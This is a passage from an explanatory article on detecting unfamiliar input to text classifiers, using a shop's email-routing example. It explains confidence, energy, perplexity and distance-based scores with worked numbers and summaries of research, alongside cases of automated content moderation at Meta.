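The cause is clearer for the Al-Aqsa hashtag, which Instagram briefly blocked in May 2021. Al-Aqsa is a mosque in Jerusalem and one of the holiest sites in Islam. According to the Associated Press, the company apologised and said its algorithms had mistaken the mosque for a militant group, the Al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigade. This resembles the shop's trouble with "bricked", where a known word has a sense that the classifier doesn't expect. People soon noticed the error because the block affected a popular hashtag during a war.

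The Intercept (2022) reported on a later review by the consultancy BSR, which found that Meta had deleted Arabic posts about the violence at a far higher rate than Hebrew ones. The gap appeared in decisions by both employees and software, so the software's unfamiliarity with Arabic can't explain all of it. A higher removal rate also doesn't necessarily mean a higher error rate, because the posts themselves may have differed.

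Harmful posts that a classifier misses are harder still to count. MPR News describes how Facebook engineers struggled to find reports of employers abusing domestic workers from the Philippines, because the company couldn't flag words in Tagalog. It also had no list of Afghan slurs to build filters from. Users in Afghanistan could in principle have reported the hate speech that the software missed, but this was difficult because, according to WIRED, the company hadn't translated its rules into Pashto or Dari, the country's main languages, and had only partly translated its reporting forms.

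### Meta's newer systems

Meta has since moved much of this work to large language models. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that these models now handle about half of the requests that used to go to human moderators, and that Meta plans to raise the share above 90% for some kinds of content. Older classifiers often handled satire and changing language poorly, and Meta expects the new models to handle nuance better and cover more languages.

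*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees told the *Guardian* in November 2026 that the company's content moderation was a mess. They said the automated systems had trouble with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and often removed posts that should have stayed up. They also said that some of the remaining human teams had only half or two-thirds of their former staff, and that users found it harder to get wrong decisions reversed.

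Meta rejected the criticism. It said that in its latest tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people, on average, when acting against violating content, and found 10% more actual violations. It added that users can appeal.

Both accounts could be true. Suppose people made mistakes at the same rate in every language, and the new systems make 20% fewer in the languages that account for 90% of decisions but 50% more in the others. Total mistakes would then fall by 13%, because 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.87. These error rates are invented, and Meta's statement gives no breakdown by language that could confirm them or rule them out. WIRED complained about the same omission in 2021, when Facebook published a worldwide average for hate speech but no figures for individual languages.

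The employees' account doesn't establish that unfamiliar input caused the errors. They work with the systems, so they are well placed to notice wrong removals, but they gave no counts. They may also judge the software harshly because colleagues have lost their jobs to it. A vague policy, a low threshold or a badly worded prompt could produce the same complaints. Neither side has said how confident the models were when they were wrong.

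The 13% figure also depends on how Meta decided which answers were right. *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise online) reports that the models' training data included human reviewers' earlier decisions on appeals. Those decisions exist only for posts whose owners appealed. Reviewers who misread a dialect would also have passed their mistakes on to the models, as the shop's billing clerk did when closing the case.

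## Detecting unfamiliar input from confidence and likelihood

The shop's developers can't rely on a clerk to notice that "Please delete my account" went to billing, so they want a score they can use to flag such messages on arrival. They could compute it from the router's outputs, which Lang and colleagues call an output-based approach, or from the probability that a language model assigns to the text. Both approaches need examples of unfamiliar messages only to measure how well they work.

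### Four scores from the logits

The usual starting point is to flag any message for which the classifier's confidence, called the *maximum softmax probability* (MSP), falls below a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel, who proposed this baseline, knew that confidence on unfamiliar input is often far too high. One of their image classifiers, trained on handwritten digits, had an average confidence of 91% on random noise.

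A detector only needs confidence to differ between familiar and unfamiliar input. If a classifier's confidence is about 0.97 on ordinary emails and about 0.93 on unfamiliar ones, a threshold of 0.95 separates them, even though 0.93 is far too high for a message that fits no label. Hendrycks and Gimpel's film-review classifier separated film reviews from product reviews with an AUROC of 0.95, but their topic classifier reached only 0.75 on the five discussion groups left out of its training.

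*Entropy* uses all the probabilities:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

The entropy is 0.23 for the parcel message, while an even split over three labels would give the maximum, ln 3 or 1.10. Entropy and confidence always rank messages in the same order when there are two labels, but they can rank them differently when there are three. For example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 have the same confidence as 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, but their entropies are 0.67 and 0.95. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried a closely related measure, the distance of the probabilities from an even split, and got nearly the same results as with confidence.

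The *maximum logit* is the largest raw score before the softmax function. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) recommended it for classifiers with many similar labels. Suppose the shop splits delivery into "late parcel" and "lost parcel", and the parcel message gets a logit of 4.0 for both. Its confidence drops from 0.95 to 0.49, although the message is as familiar as before. The maximum logit stays at 4.0. In the paper's tests on photographs, using the maximum logit instead of confidence raised the average AUROC from 0.760 to 0.858 for a classifier with 365 kinds of scene. With only ten classes, the gain was about 0.001.

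The *energy score* combines all the logits:

E(x) = −ln(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

The sum in brackets is the softmax denominator. Higher energy means a more unusual input. The table compares the parcel message with a message whose logits are all 4.0 lower.

| Score | Logits 4.0, 0.5, 0.2 | Logits 0, −3.5, −3.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Entropy | 0.23 | 0.23 |
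| Maximum logit | 4.0 | 0 |
| Energy | −4.05 | −0.05 |

Confidence and entropy can't tell the two messages apart, but the maximum logit and energy can. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, express the connection as

ln(confidence) = maximum logit + energy

For the parcel message, the logarithm of the confidence is 4.0 − 4.05 = −0.05, so the confidence is about 0.95. If an unfamiliar message lowers every logit by the same amount, the maximum logit falls and the energy rises by that amount, but the confidence doesn't change.

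With its sign flipped, the energy score exceeds the maximum logit by at most ln n, where n is the number of labels (1.10 for three labels), so the two scores often give similar results.

Neither would help much with "Please delete my account". In the simple router that adds up one weight per word, that message has logits of 3.7, 0.5 and 0.2, so its energy is −3.77, close to the parcel message's −4.05. Accidentally pasting the parcel message twice doubles its logits and moves its energy to −8.00, so the doubled message scores as more familiar than the original.

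### What training does to energy

Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary training lowers the energy of familiar input. Each training email pushes the correct label's logit up in proportion to 1 − p, where p is that label's probability, and pushes every other logit down in proportion to its label's probability. For the parcel message, the pushes are +0.050, −0.029 and −0.021. The largest logit dominates the energy, so raising it lowers the energy.

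In one example, an image classifier had almost the same confidence in a familiar picture (1.0) and an unfamiliar one (0.99), but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Across six sets of unfamiliar images, using energy instead of confidence reduced the average FPR95 from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose by only about 0.01, and it fell on two of the six sets.

Marín (2026) objects in *ZeroPoint* that the training loss never fixes the overall level of the logits. The loss depends only on the probabilities, so adding the same constant to all of a message's logits leaves it unchanged, and the constant can differ between messages. This is also why the three pushes on the parcel message add up to zero. A threshold on energy therefore relies on a quantity that training doesn't control.

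Both arguments are sound. Training tends to lower energy on the training emails as a side effect of raising the correct logits. But the loss doesn't require energy to be higher on other text, so whether it is higher has to be measured for each classifier.

Marín's own model, ZeroPoint, gives "no option fits" a fixed energy of zero and measures every other option against it. An early version was better at separating support tickets that had a correct option from those that didn't than a "none of the above" class with a learned energy (AUROC 0.679 against 0.599). In the released design, the advantage nearly vanished, and both methods made the same share of correct decisions. Most of the benefit came from training on lists in which no option was right. The lack of a reference level is a real gap in the theory of energy scores, but these results suggest that the choice of training examples matters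 more.

### Tests on language models since 2025

*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (Abbas, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) tested confidence and energy on two classifiers built from Llama 2, an open 13-billion-parameter model from 2023. One classifier labels online comments as toxic or not, and the other decides whether a chatbot's answer encourages unethical behaviour. The table gives FPR95 (lower is better).

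| Classifier | Unfamiliar text | Confidence | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | Maths problems | 100% | 96% |
| Toxic comments | Programming tasks | 100% | 81% |
| Toxic comments | Film-review sentences | 92% | 70% |
| Toxic comments | Another toxicity dataset | 93% | 85% |
| Unethical answers | Maths problems | 91% | 47% |
| Unethical answers | Programming tasks | 99% | 35% |
| Unethical answers | Two other categories of harm | 90% | 93% |
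| Unethical answers | Two further categories of harm | 93% | 93% |

Energy scores detected unfamiliar texts better than confidence did in seven of the eight comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin, but still accepted at least a third of them in every comparison. Li and colleagues found similarly poor results for all four logit scores, with an average FPR95 above 60% across 14 image classifiers.

The programming tasks show how an FPR95 of 100% can arise. Their AUROC with confidence was 0.78, so the classifier was less sure of them than of most comments. But to accept 95% of ordinary comments, the detector needs a confidence threshold so low that every programming task scored above it. A classifier with many ambiguous training texts will tend to have this problem, because the detector flags unfamiliar text only when the classifier is less confident about it than about the hardest familiar text.

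A toxicity classifier that accepts a maths problem and labels it "not toxic" has made no mistake. Abbas and colleagues therefore also measured errors directly, using a smaller Llama 2 and four mixtures of familiar text and similar but unfamiliar text. They removed the inputs with the most unusual scores and counted the wrong labels among the rest. When they used energy as the score, removing inputs hardly reduced the error rate for any mixture.

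One likely reason is that energy does not measure how close the top two labels are. Logits of 4.0 and 4.0 give an energy of −4.69, which suggests very familiar input, even though the classifier rates both labels equally likely. Confidence would be 0.5, which would indicate the uncertainty.

In Marín's 2026 experiments, detection depended heavily on the kind of unfamiliar text. An early version of ZeroPoint was compared with a classifier that used the same text encoder but scored inputs by softmax confidence over the listed options. This classifier detected out-of-scope requests to a digital assistant with an AUROC of 0.963. On support tickets whose correct queue was missing from the list, its AUROC was only 0.556, because the remaining queues included some that were very similar to the correct one. Laya, using an energy score, reached 0.615 on the same tickets.

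The largest commercial models don't return a score for every option, so Marín asked them to state their confidence and gave them the option "None of these". One column of the table shows the share of all 900 cases they answered correctly, and the others show how often they chose a listed option with a confidence of at least 0.9 when none was right.

| Model | Correct decisions | Confident mistakes, all tests | Confident mistakes, tickets with missing queue |
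|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 59.6% | 1.8% | 4.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 57.0% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59.9% | 26.0% | 66.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 58.9% | 24.4% | 61.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 58.0% | 22.7% | 52.7% |

The two companies' models made about the same number of correct decisions, so the gap comes from their stated confidence. The GPT models' stated confidence was almost always high, so a threshold does little to separate their mistakes from their correct answers. A model that is rarely confident can make few confident mistakes, but a threshold will also send many of its correct answers to review. Strands Decider, an open decision model in the same test, made no confident mistakes, but it gave only 37% of its correct answers a probability of 0.9 or more. A company that set its threshold at 0.9 and then changed supplier could go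 from almost no silent errors to many, or could end up with a long queue for its reviewers.

### Perplexity

A language model estimates the probability of each token given the tokens before it. If the shop fine-tunes one on its old emails, ordinary emails should become easy to predict and other text should remain harder. The usual summary is *perplexity*:

perplexity = exp(−(1/m) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁))

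Here m is the number of tokens. Perplexity equals 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities (*Chronology of Multi-Agent Interactions for Provenance of Evolving Information*, 2025). A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty was, on average, the same as for a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

The probabilities in this table are invented, and each word counts as one token.

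| Message | Word probabilities | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| "My parcel has not arrived" | 0.2, 0.25, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8 | 2.63 |
| "Please delete my account" | 0.1, 0.01, 0.6, 0.7 | 7.0 |
| "My Zyntra has not arrived" | 0.2, 0.00001, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8 | 19.9 |
| "yo where's my stuff" | 0.001, 0.1, 0.5, 0.02 | 31.6 |

The deletion request is the only message here that the router can't label correctly, yet two of the other three have a higher perplexity. A new product name is enough to give a familiar request a high perplexity. In a 100-word email, the same name would raise perplexity by only about 11%, so these false alarms mostly affect short messages.

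*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, by Arora and colleagues, is the main comparison of confidence and perplexity on text. Its perplexity formula omits the minus sign, so it gives the geometric mean, which is the inverse of perplexity. The parcel message would score 0.38 instead of 2.63. This is consistent with the paper's rule, which flags texts that score below the threshold. Applying that rule to perplexity as usually defined would flag familiar texts and accept unfamiliar ones.

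### Why a change of style can leave confidence unchanged

Arora and colleagues explain mathematically why the two scores should notice different things. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of label y for a text x is

p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / Σ p(x | y′) p(y′)

where the sum covers every label y′. Background features φ_b don't depend on the label. If they are also independent of the semantic features φₛ within each label, then

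p(x | y) = p(φ_b) p(φₛ | y)

The factor p(φ_b) now appears in the numerator and in every term of the sum, so it cancels:

p(y | x) = p(φₛ | y) p(y) / Σ p(φₛ | y′) p(y′)

The background has disappeared. But the likelihood of the text, p(x) = p(φ_b) p(φₛ), still contains it.

Suppose that, for every team, 99.9% of the shop's training emails are formal and 0.1% are in chat style. A classifier that output the true probabilities would be equally confident about a parcel question in either style, but the likelihood of the chat version would be about a thousand times lower.

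Real classifiers only approximate these probabilities, and they can learn background features by accident. Arora and colleagues used classifier confidence to tell film reviews from Yelp reviews, and a larger classifier had a much higher AUROC than a smaller one. They suspect that the larger one had learned something about the background.

### A simulation with two clouds of points

To check the argument without the errors of a trained model, Arora and colleagues generated artificial data from two *Gaussians*, bell-shaped clouds of points. Each point had 200 coordinates, some semantic and the rest background. The two labels had different averages on the semantic coordinates and the same average on the background ones. Because they chose the distributions, they could compute the exact confidence and density (how common points are at a given place).

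In a version with one coordinate of each kind, the clouds are centred at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and both have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The first coordinate, s, is semantic. The best possible classifier gives the second label a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−2s)).

| Point | Confidence | Density compared with (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the centre of a cloud | 0.88 | 1 |
| (1, 5), the background has shifted | 0.88 | 0.000004 |
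| (0, 0), no evidence for either label | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| (5, 0), far too much evidence for one label | 0.99995 | 0.0003 |

Confidence does not detect the background shift at all, and density does not flag the point halfway between the two clouds. That point is slightly more typical of the data as a whole than the centre of either cloud.

The full simulation gave the same pattern. Moving both clouds along the background coordinates never improved detection by confidence, because the classifier's weights on those coordinates are zero. When OOD points instead shared fewer semantic features with the training data, confidence generally detected them better than density did.

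That second result depends on how they simulated a new class. Their OOD points had less of the evidence that the classifier uses, so its confidence fell. "Please delete my account" is closer to the last row of the table, because the word "account" is strong evidence for the wrong label.

### RoBERTa and GPT-2 on real text

Arora and colleagues then ran the comparison on real datasets. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, to measure confidence, and GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to measure perplexity. Both had just over 100 million parameters, which is very small by current standards, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The table shows AUROC for seven of the 14 pairs of datasets. SNLI, MNLI and RTE are natural language inference datasets.

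| Trained on | OOD text | Confidence | Perplexity | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five news topics | 36 other news topics | 0.789 | 0.602 | No correct label |
| Four Wikipedia categories | Ten other categories | 0.888 | 0.754 | No correct label |
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | IMDB (full film reviews) | 0.662 | 0.979 | −1.8 |
| SST-2 | Yelp (business reviews) | 0.575 | 0.987 | +0.6 |
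| SNLI | RTE | 0.787 | 0.946 | −22.6 |
| MNLI | RTE | 0.765 | 0.680 | −8.3 |
| RTE | SNLI | 0.451 | 0.812 | +6.9 |

The results matched the theory about as closely as results on real text are likely to. Confidence did better than perplexity on both sets of unseen classes. Perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 background shifts, all except the one between MNLI and RTE.

Confidence's advantage over perplexity on new classes is less certain than the table suggests. Only two pairs test new classes, and when they are measured by FAR95 instead of AUROC, perplexity does better on the Wikipedia categories and confidence does better on the other pair.

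### When a missed input does no harm

Perplexity has a much higher AUROC than confidence for telling IMDB reviews from SST-2 sentences, but it may be the worse choice for a company that only wants correct labels. The SST-2 classifier labels 92.0% of IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 93.8% of SST-2 sentences. A detector that caught 95% of 1,000 IMDB reviews would send 950 to a person. If the mistakes are spread evenly, about 76 of those reviews have wrong labels, and the person would also have to read the 874 that were already labeled correctly.

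The same calculation gives a different result for a classifier trained on SNLI and tested on RTE. Its accuracy falls from 90.1% to 67.5%, so the classifier mislabels about 309 of 950 flagged texts. Flagging unfamiliar text is much more useful here, although the type of shift is officially the same.

A low AUROC for confidence can be a good sign. If a well-calibrated classifier is right about Yelp reviews as often as about film reviews, it should be equally confident in both, so its confidence can't distinguish them. Arora and colleagues' published figures for 12 background shifts give a correlation of 0.75 between the loss of accuracy and the AUROC of confidence, compared with 0.29 for perplexity. These correlations are rough because the shifts reuse the same six datasets, but they suggest that confidence responded more to the loss of accuracy, while perplexity responded to differences in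 the text.

Confidence is still not a reliable safety check. Even for SNLI and RTE, where nearly a third of the labels were wrong, the detector flagged 61% of familiar texts when set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones.

### Repetition and length

Copying and pasting a strange message can lower its perplexity, because language models tend to give higher probability to phrases that have already appeared in the text. Suppose the customer who wrote "yo where's my stuff" pastes the message three more times, and the model gives each repeated word a probability of 0.9. The perplexity falls from 31.6 to 2.57, just below that of the parcel message, so the detector rates the text as more ordinary even though a person would find it stranger.

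Arora and colleagues found this in tests designed to mislead inference models. One test added "and true is true" five times to one sentence of each pair, and perplexity had an AUROC of 0.196, far worse than guessing. It scored 0.045 on pairs of nearly identical sentences in which one word was replaced with its opposite. Confidence did little better than chance on both, at 0.516 and 0.553. Perplexity also missed single spelling errors, with an AUROC of 0.439.

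Newer work on text generation has the same problem, because researchers often use perplexity to judge the quality of generated text. *Open CDLM* (2026) reports an average perplexity of 4.14 for texts that repeat the same passage and 22.16 for texts stitched together from unrelated pieces. *RangeSWA* (2026) recommends reading perplexity alongside a count of repeated four-word sequences, and a detector could use the same check. Perplexity can also be misleadingly low for reasons other than repetition. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that if a model predicts some long enough sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence with very low perplexity that the model gets wrong.

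Detectors that use a text's total likelihood, rather than the average per token, also fail because of length. Each extra token multiplies the total by a number below 1. If every token has a probability of 0.3, the log-likelihood is about −12 for ten tokens and −120 for a hundred, so a short text looks more familiar than a long one regardless of content.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) show in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* how badly text length can distort likelihood scores. They used long posts from 20 Newsgroups as familiar text and single SST-2 sentences as unfamiliar text. With a Llama 2 model, likelihood had an AUROC of 0.008. Reversing the score would give 0.992, but the detector would only be measuring length. Perplexity removes this bias by averaging over tokens, though one rare word can still dominate the average of a short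 message.

### Comparing two language models

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to divide the likelihood under the original language model by the likelihood under a version fine-tuned on the familiar text:

S(x) = p_original(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

A high ratio suggests unfamiliar text. Because length and repetition affect both models in similar ways, much of their effect should cancel, leaving a measure of how much fine-tuning helped with the text. On the newsgroup posts and SST-2 sentences, the AUROC rose from 0.008 to 1.000.

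The ratio assumes that unfamiliar text is normal language from another source, which the original model can predict fairly well. Spam with deliberate misspellings breaks this assumption. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on ordinary text messages and used it to find spam, plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.960 and the ratio only 0.866.

*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) used the ratio as a baseline with two of Google's Gemma 2 models. The ratio detected unfamiliar text almost perfectly when the text came from a different dataset, but much less well when it came from a new class in the same dataset.

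| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups posts | IMDB film reviews | 0.995–0.998 | 1–2% |
| Requests matching 150 intents | Requests matching none of them | 0.85–0.87 | 56–64% |
| One topic from a news collection | The other three topics | 0.73–0.82 | 67–80% |

The second row uses digital-assistant requests from Larson and colleagues and is closest to the shop's problem. A detector that accepts 56% of out-of-scope requests would send most customers who want to delete an account to the wrong team.

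Some of the errors on news topics may be unavoidable because the topics overlap. Shaheen and Mendelson found technology stories about Intel's profits that read like business news. But overlap can't explain all of the errors, because their own detector, which tracks the features that become active inside the smaller Gemma model, reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.98 on the same four splits.

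## Detecting unfamiliar input from distance between representations

Confidence, energy and the other logit scores use only the logits, one number per label. In a router built on BERT, the output layer turns a message vector of 768 numbers into three logits, so two messages can have nearly the same logits but very different vectors. "Please delete my account" gets logits like those of a billing email, but its vector may be far from the vector of any billing email. Distance-based detectors check for this by comparing a new text's vector with the vectors of the training texts.

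### Distance from the class means

The best-known score uses the *Mahalanobis distance*, which allows for the fact that training texts vary more in some directions than in others. It takes four steps:

1. Run each training text through the model and store its vector h, usually the one that the output layer reads.
2. Average the vectors of all texts with label c to get the class mean μ_c, and repeat this for every label.
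3. Subtract from each vector the mean of its own class, and compute the covariance matrix Σ of the differences. This one matrix describes how texts spread around their means, and all classes share it.
4. Score a new text by its distance from the closest class mean:

M(x) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

A higher score means a more unusual text. (M is a squared distance, but taking the square root wouldn't change the ranking.) Some papers flip the sign. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), for example, defines the score as −M, so familiar texts score highest.

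Suppose that vectors have only two entries, and that the shop has two teams with four training emails each.

| Team | Vectors of the training emails | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | (2, 1), (6, 1), (4, 0.5), (4, 1.5) | (4, 1) |
| Billing | (2, 5), (6, 5), (4, 4.5), (4, 5.5) | (4, 5) |

Around the team means, the first entry has a variance of 2 and the second a variance of 0.125, and the two don't vary together. The squared distance from a mean is therefore a²/2 + b²/0.125, where a and b are the differences in the first and second entries.

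A long, rambling complaint about a parcel is at (7, 1), and "Please delete my account" is at (4, 3.5). By ordinary distance, the complaint is more unusual, because it is 3 from the delivery mean while the deletion request is only 1.5 from the billing mean. By Mahalanobis score, the deletion request is more unusual, with 1.5²/0.125 = 18 compared with 3²/2 = 4.5 for the complaint. The order changes because the score accounts for how much emails to the same team vary in each entry, and two such emails can differ by 4 in the first entry but never by more than 1 in the second.

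The method models the vectors in each class as a normal distribution, with the same shape and spread for every class, but real classes may not be distributed this way. A variant called Mahalanobis++ first scales every vector to length 1 so that the score doesn't depend on the vectors' original lengths.

### Distance from the nearest texts

The *k-nearest-neighbour* (k-NN) score requires no assumption about the shape of a class. Developers scale all the training vectors to length 1 and store them. They scale a new text's vector the same way, measure its Euclidean distance to every stored vector, and use the k-th smallest distance as the score. If k is greater than 1, a single odd email in the training data can't make similar emails look familiar.

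Here are the scores for the two messages, with k = 2:

| Score | Rambling complaint, (7, 1) | Deletion request, (4, 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distance to the closest mean | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Mahalanobis score | 4.5 | 18 |
| k-NN distance without scaling | 3.04 | 2.0 |
| k-NN distance with scaling | 0.02 | 0.13 |

Scaling changes the k-NN ranking because the complaint's vector is longer than those of some delivery emails but points in almost the same direction. If the deletion request had instead had a long vector in a familiar direction, scaling would have made the request look familiar.

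A Mahalanobis detector stores one mean per class and one matrix. A k-NN detector must compare each new text with individual training texts, which *ReMaD* (2026) notes can take a lot of computation for large datasets. This would not be a problem with the shop's few thousand emails.

### Training the classes apart

Both scores depend on where the model places texts in its representation space. Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, tried to improve these positions during fine-tuning without using any OOD text. They assumed that a model trained to keep the known classes far apart would also keep new classes away from them, so they used each class as a substitute for text unfamiliar to the others.

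Their method adds a *contrastive loss* to the usual cross-entropy loss. For two texts with the same label, the penalty is the squared distance between their vectors. For two texts with different labels, it is ξ minus the squared distance, or zero if that is negative. The margin ξ is the largest squared distance between any two texts with the same label in the current batch. In the two-entry example, ξ is 16, the squared distance between the delivery emails at (2, 1) and (6, 1). The delivery email at (4, 1.5) and the billing email at (4, 4.5) have a squared distance of 9, so that pair adds a penalty of 7 and training pushes the two apart.

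Zhou and colleagues also tried an older contrastive loss based on the angle between vectors. This loss almost stops pushing classes apart once they are moderately separated, and the version with a margin worked better. The margin version combined with the Mahalanobis score gave near-perfect detection in their tests.

### Pre-trained and fine-tuned RoBERTa

Two years later, in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) asked whether a detector needs a fine-tuned model. They computed distance scores from RoBERTa as released, then from three versions fine-tuned on the familiar data for ten epochs (passes through the data). One version used cross-entropy alone. Another was first trained further on the familiar texts using RoBERTa's original task, predicting hidden words. The third added the angle-based contrastive loss. The table gives FPR95 for the Mahalanobis score (lower is better).

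| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Not fine-tuned | Cross-entropy | Extra pre-training | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | RTE (inference) | 0% | 28.5% | 35.2% | 24.8% |
| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB film reviews | 1.2% | 20.6% | 15.9% | 15.0% |
| 20 Newsgroups | Digital-assistant requests | 0% | 18.9% | 21.3% | 23.0% |
| IMDB film reviews | SST-2 film-review sentences | 0.4% | 61.8% | 68.3% | 80.0% |
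| Some news categories | Other categories, same source | 93.9% | 46.7% | 50.2% | 46.7% |

Whenever the unfamiliar text came from a different dataset, the model detected it almost perfectly before fine-tuning, and every fine-tuned version did worse. Fine-tuning helped when the text came from new categories in the same news source. It raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score from 0.550, barely better than guessing, to 0.877. The k-NN score was better both before and after fine-tuning, rising from 0.816 to 0.925.

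Uppaal and colleagues also ran the method of Zhou and colleagues on the seven pairs with 20 Newsgroups as familiar text, and its near-perfect results didn't carry over to all of them. Its FPR95 was only 0.5% on the digital-assistant requests, but 31.2% on RTE and 38.3% on news stories, both worse than plain cross-entropy.

In the last row of the table, the published values for the cross-entropy and contrastive versions are identical on all eight measures, to three decimal places, although they were different models with different accuracy. One set of figures is probably a copying mistake. The conclusion doesn't depend on these figures, since the version with extra pre-training also had an AUROC of 0.876.

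Anyone implementing these scores from the papers should also check the signs. Zhou and colleagues print the Mahalanobis score with a minus sign that makes familiar texts look the most unusual, and Uppaal and colleagues omit the minus sign that their decision rule requires.

### How fine-tuning rearranges the clusters

To explain the reversal, Uppaal and colleagues measured angles between vectors before fine-tuning and after one epoch of it.

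| Familiar text | Model | Average angle between class means | Average angle between a text and its class mean | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | Not fine-tuned | 1.5° | 4.3° | 5% |
| 20 Newsgroups | Cross-entropy | 91.0° | 19.6° | 79% |
| News categories | Not fine-tuned | 3.1° | 9.2° | 5% |
| News categories | Cross-entropy | 88.7° | 33.9° | 75% |

Before fine-tuning, newsgroup posts on all subjects form one tight cluster, and RTE sentences form another. A detector can easily tell the two clusters apart, but a classifier can't use them to sort posts by subject. Fine-tuning splits the newsgroup cluster into a separate cluster for each subject and moves these far apart. RTE sentences no longer have their own cluster. The model places each one between the clusters for the subjects it resembles most, often close enough to one of them that the detector treats it as familiar.

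Before fine-tuning, the representations of news stories from unseen categories lie inside the cluster of familiar stories, because the stories share a source and style, so distance from the cluster cannot reveal them. Fine-tuning moves the known categories apart, and stories that belong to none of them tend to end up in the gaps, where they are easier to detect. Uppaal and colleagues found that one epoch of fine-tuning raised the angle between familiar and unfamiliar stories from 0.1 to 12.2 degrees.

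A cooking recipe pasted into the shop's inbox resembles the RTE case, so a model that hasn't been fine-tuned should detect it. "Please delete my account" is closer to the unseen news categories. Detecting it requires a model trained to separate messages by team, because it comes from the same customers and is written in the same style as the shop's usual messages.

Stopping fine-tuning early is one compromise. In the version with extra pre-training, the AUROC for RTE was 0.955 after one epoch and 0.919 after ten. Freezing RoBERTa and training only the output layer would leave the clusters intact, but in Uppaal and colleagues' tests this reached only 61% accuracy after 100 epochs, while fine-tuning the whole network reached 86% in ten. A developer could also run two models, an untouched one to catch foreign text and a fine-tuned one to label messages and catch new kinds of request. That roughly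 doubles the computation, and each detector adds its own false alarms.

The perfect scores come from easy comparisons. Newsgroup posts are much longer than the short texts in several of the other datasets, so a detector might need little more than length to tell them apart.

### Too few examples to measure the spread

A new router may start with only a few labelled emails per team. That can be too few for the standard Mahalanobis score, which needs the variance of the texts in every direction. A set of 60 texts can vary around its mean in at most 59 directions, but RoBERTa's vectors have 768 dimensions. The measured variance in the remaining directions is zero, so the covariance matrix has no inverse. Software usually substitutes a *pseudoinverse*, which ignores those directions.

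In the two-entry example, suppose the shop has only the delivery emails at (2, 1) and (6, 1). Their mean is (4, 1), and they don't vary in the second entry. The deletion request at (4, 3.5) differs from the mean only in that entry, so the pseudoinverse gives it a distance of 0, as if it were a typical delivery email.

Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, fixed this with *shrinkage*, which mixes the measured matrix with a simple one that has the same variance in every direction:

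Σ_shrunk = (1 − α) Σ + α (tr(Σ) / d) I

Here tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances, d is the number of entries, and I is the identity matrix. Talur and colleagues set α to 0.1. For the two delivery emails, the variances 4 and 0 become 3.8 and 0.2, and the deletion request's score rises from 0 to 2.5²/0.2 = 31.25.

They first checked that the covariance matrix was the problem. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on five examples of each intent in a set of requests to a digital assistant, 60 texts in all. With a covariance matrix computed from those 60 texts, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.850. With the same model and a matrix computed from about 30,000 texts, the AUROC was 0.989, and most of the improvement came with the first 400 texts. Five examples per intent had been enough for the model to learn useful vectors, but too few to measure how those vectors were spread.

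The next table shows what shrinkage achieved without any extra texts. All figures are AUROC with five examples per intent, averaged over 20 runs.

| Dataset | Mahalanobis, pseudoinverse | Mahalanobis, shrinkage | Energy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 3 broad intents | 0.714 | 0.949 | 0.934 | 0.930 |
| SNIPS, 5 intents | 0.766 | 0.902 | 0.889 | 0.893 |
| ROSTD, original intents | 0.851 | 0.944 | 0.939 | 0.921 |
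| CLINC150, 150 intents | 0.943 | 0.948 | 0.950 | 0.941 |

Shrinkage helped the distance score most where examples were scarcest. With 150 intents, five examples each already make 750 texts, and the benefit nearly disappeared; with ten each, it was gone. With shrinkage, the distance score leads energy by about 0.01 on the first three datasets, which is less than the variation between runs, so a developer who already uses energy has little reason to switch. Discarding all the covariances and keeping only the variances worked almost as well as shrinkage.

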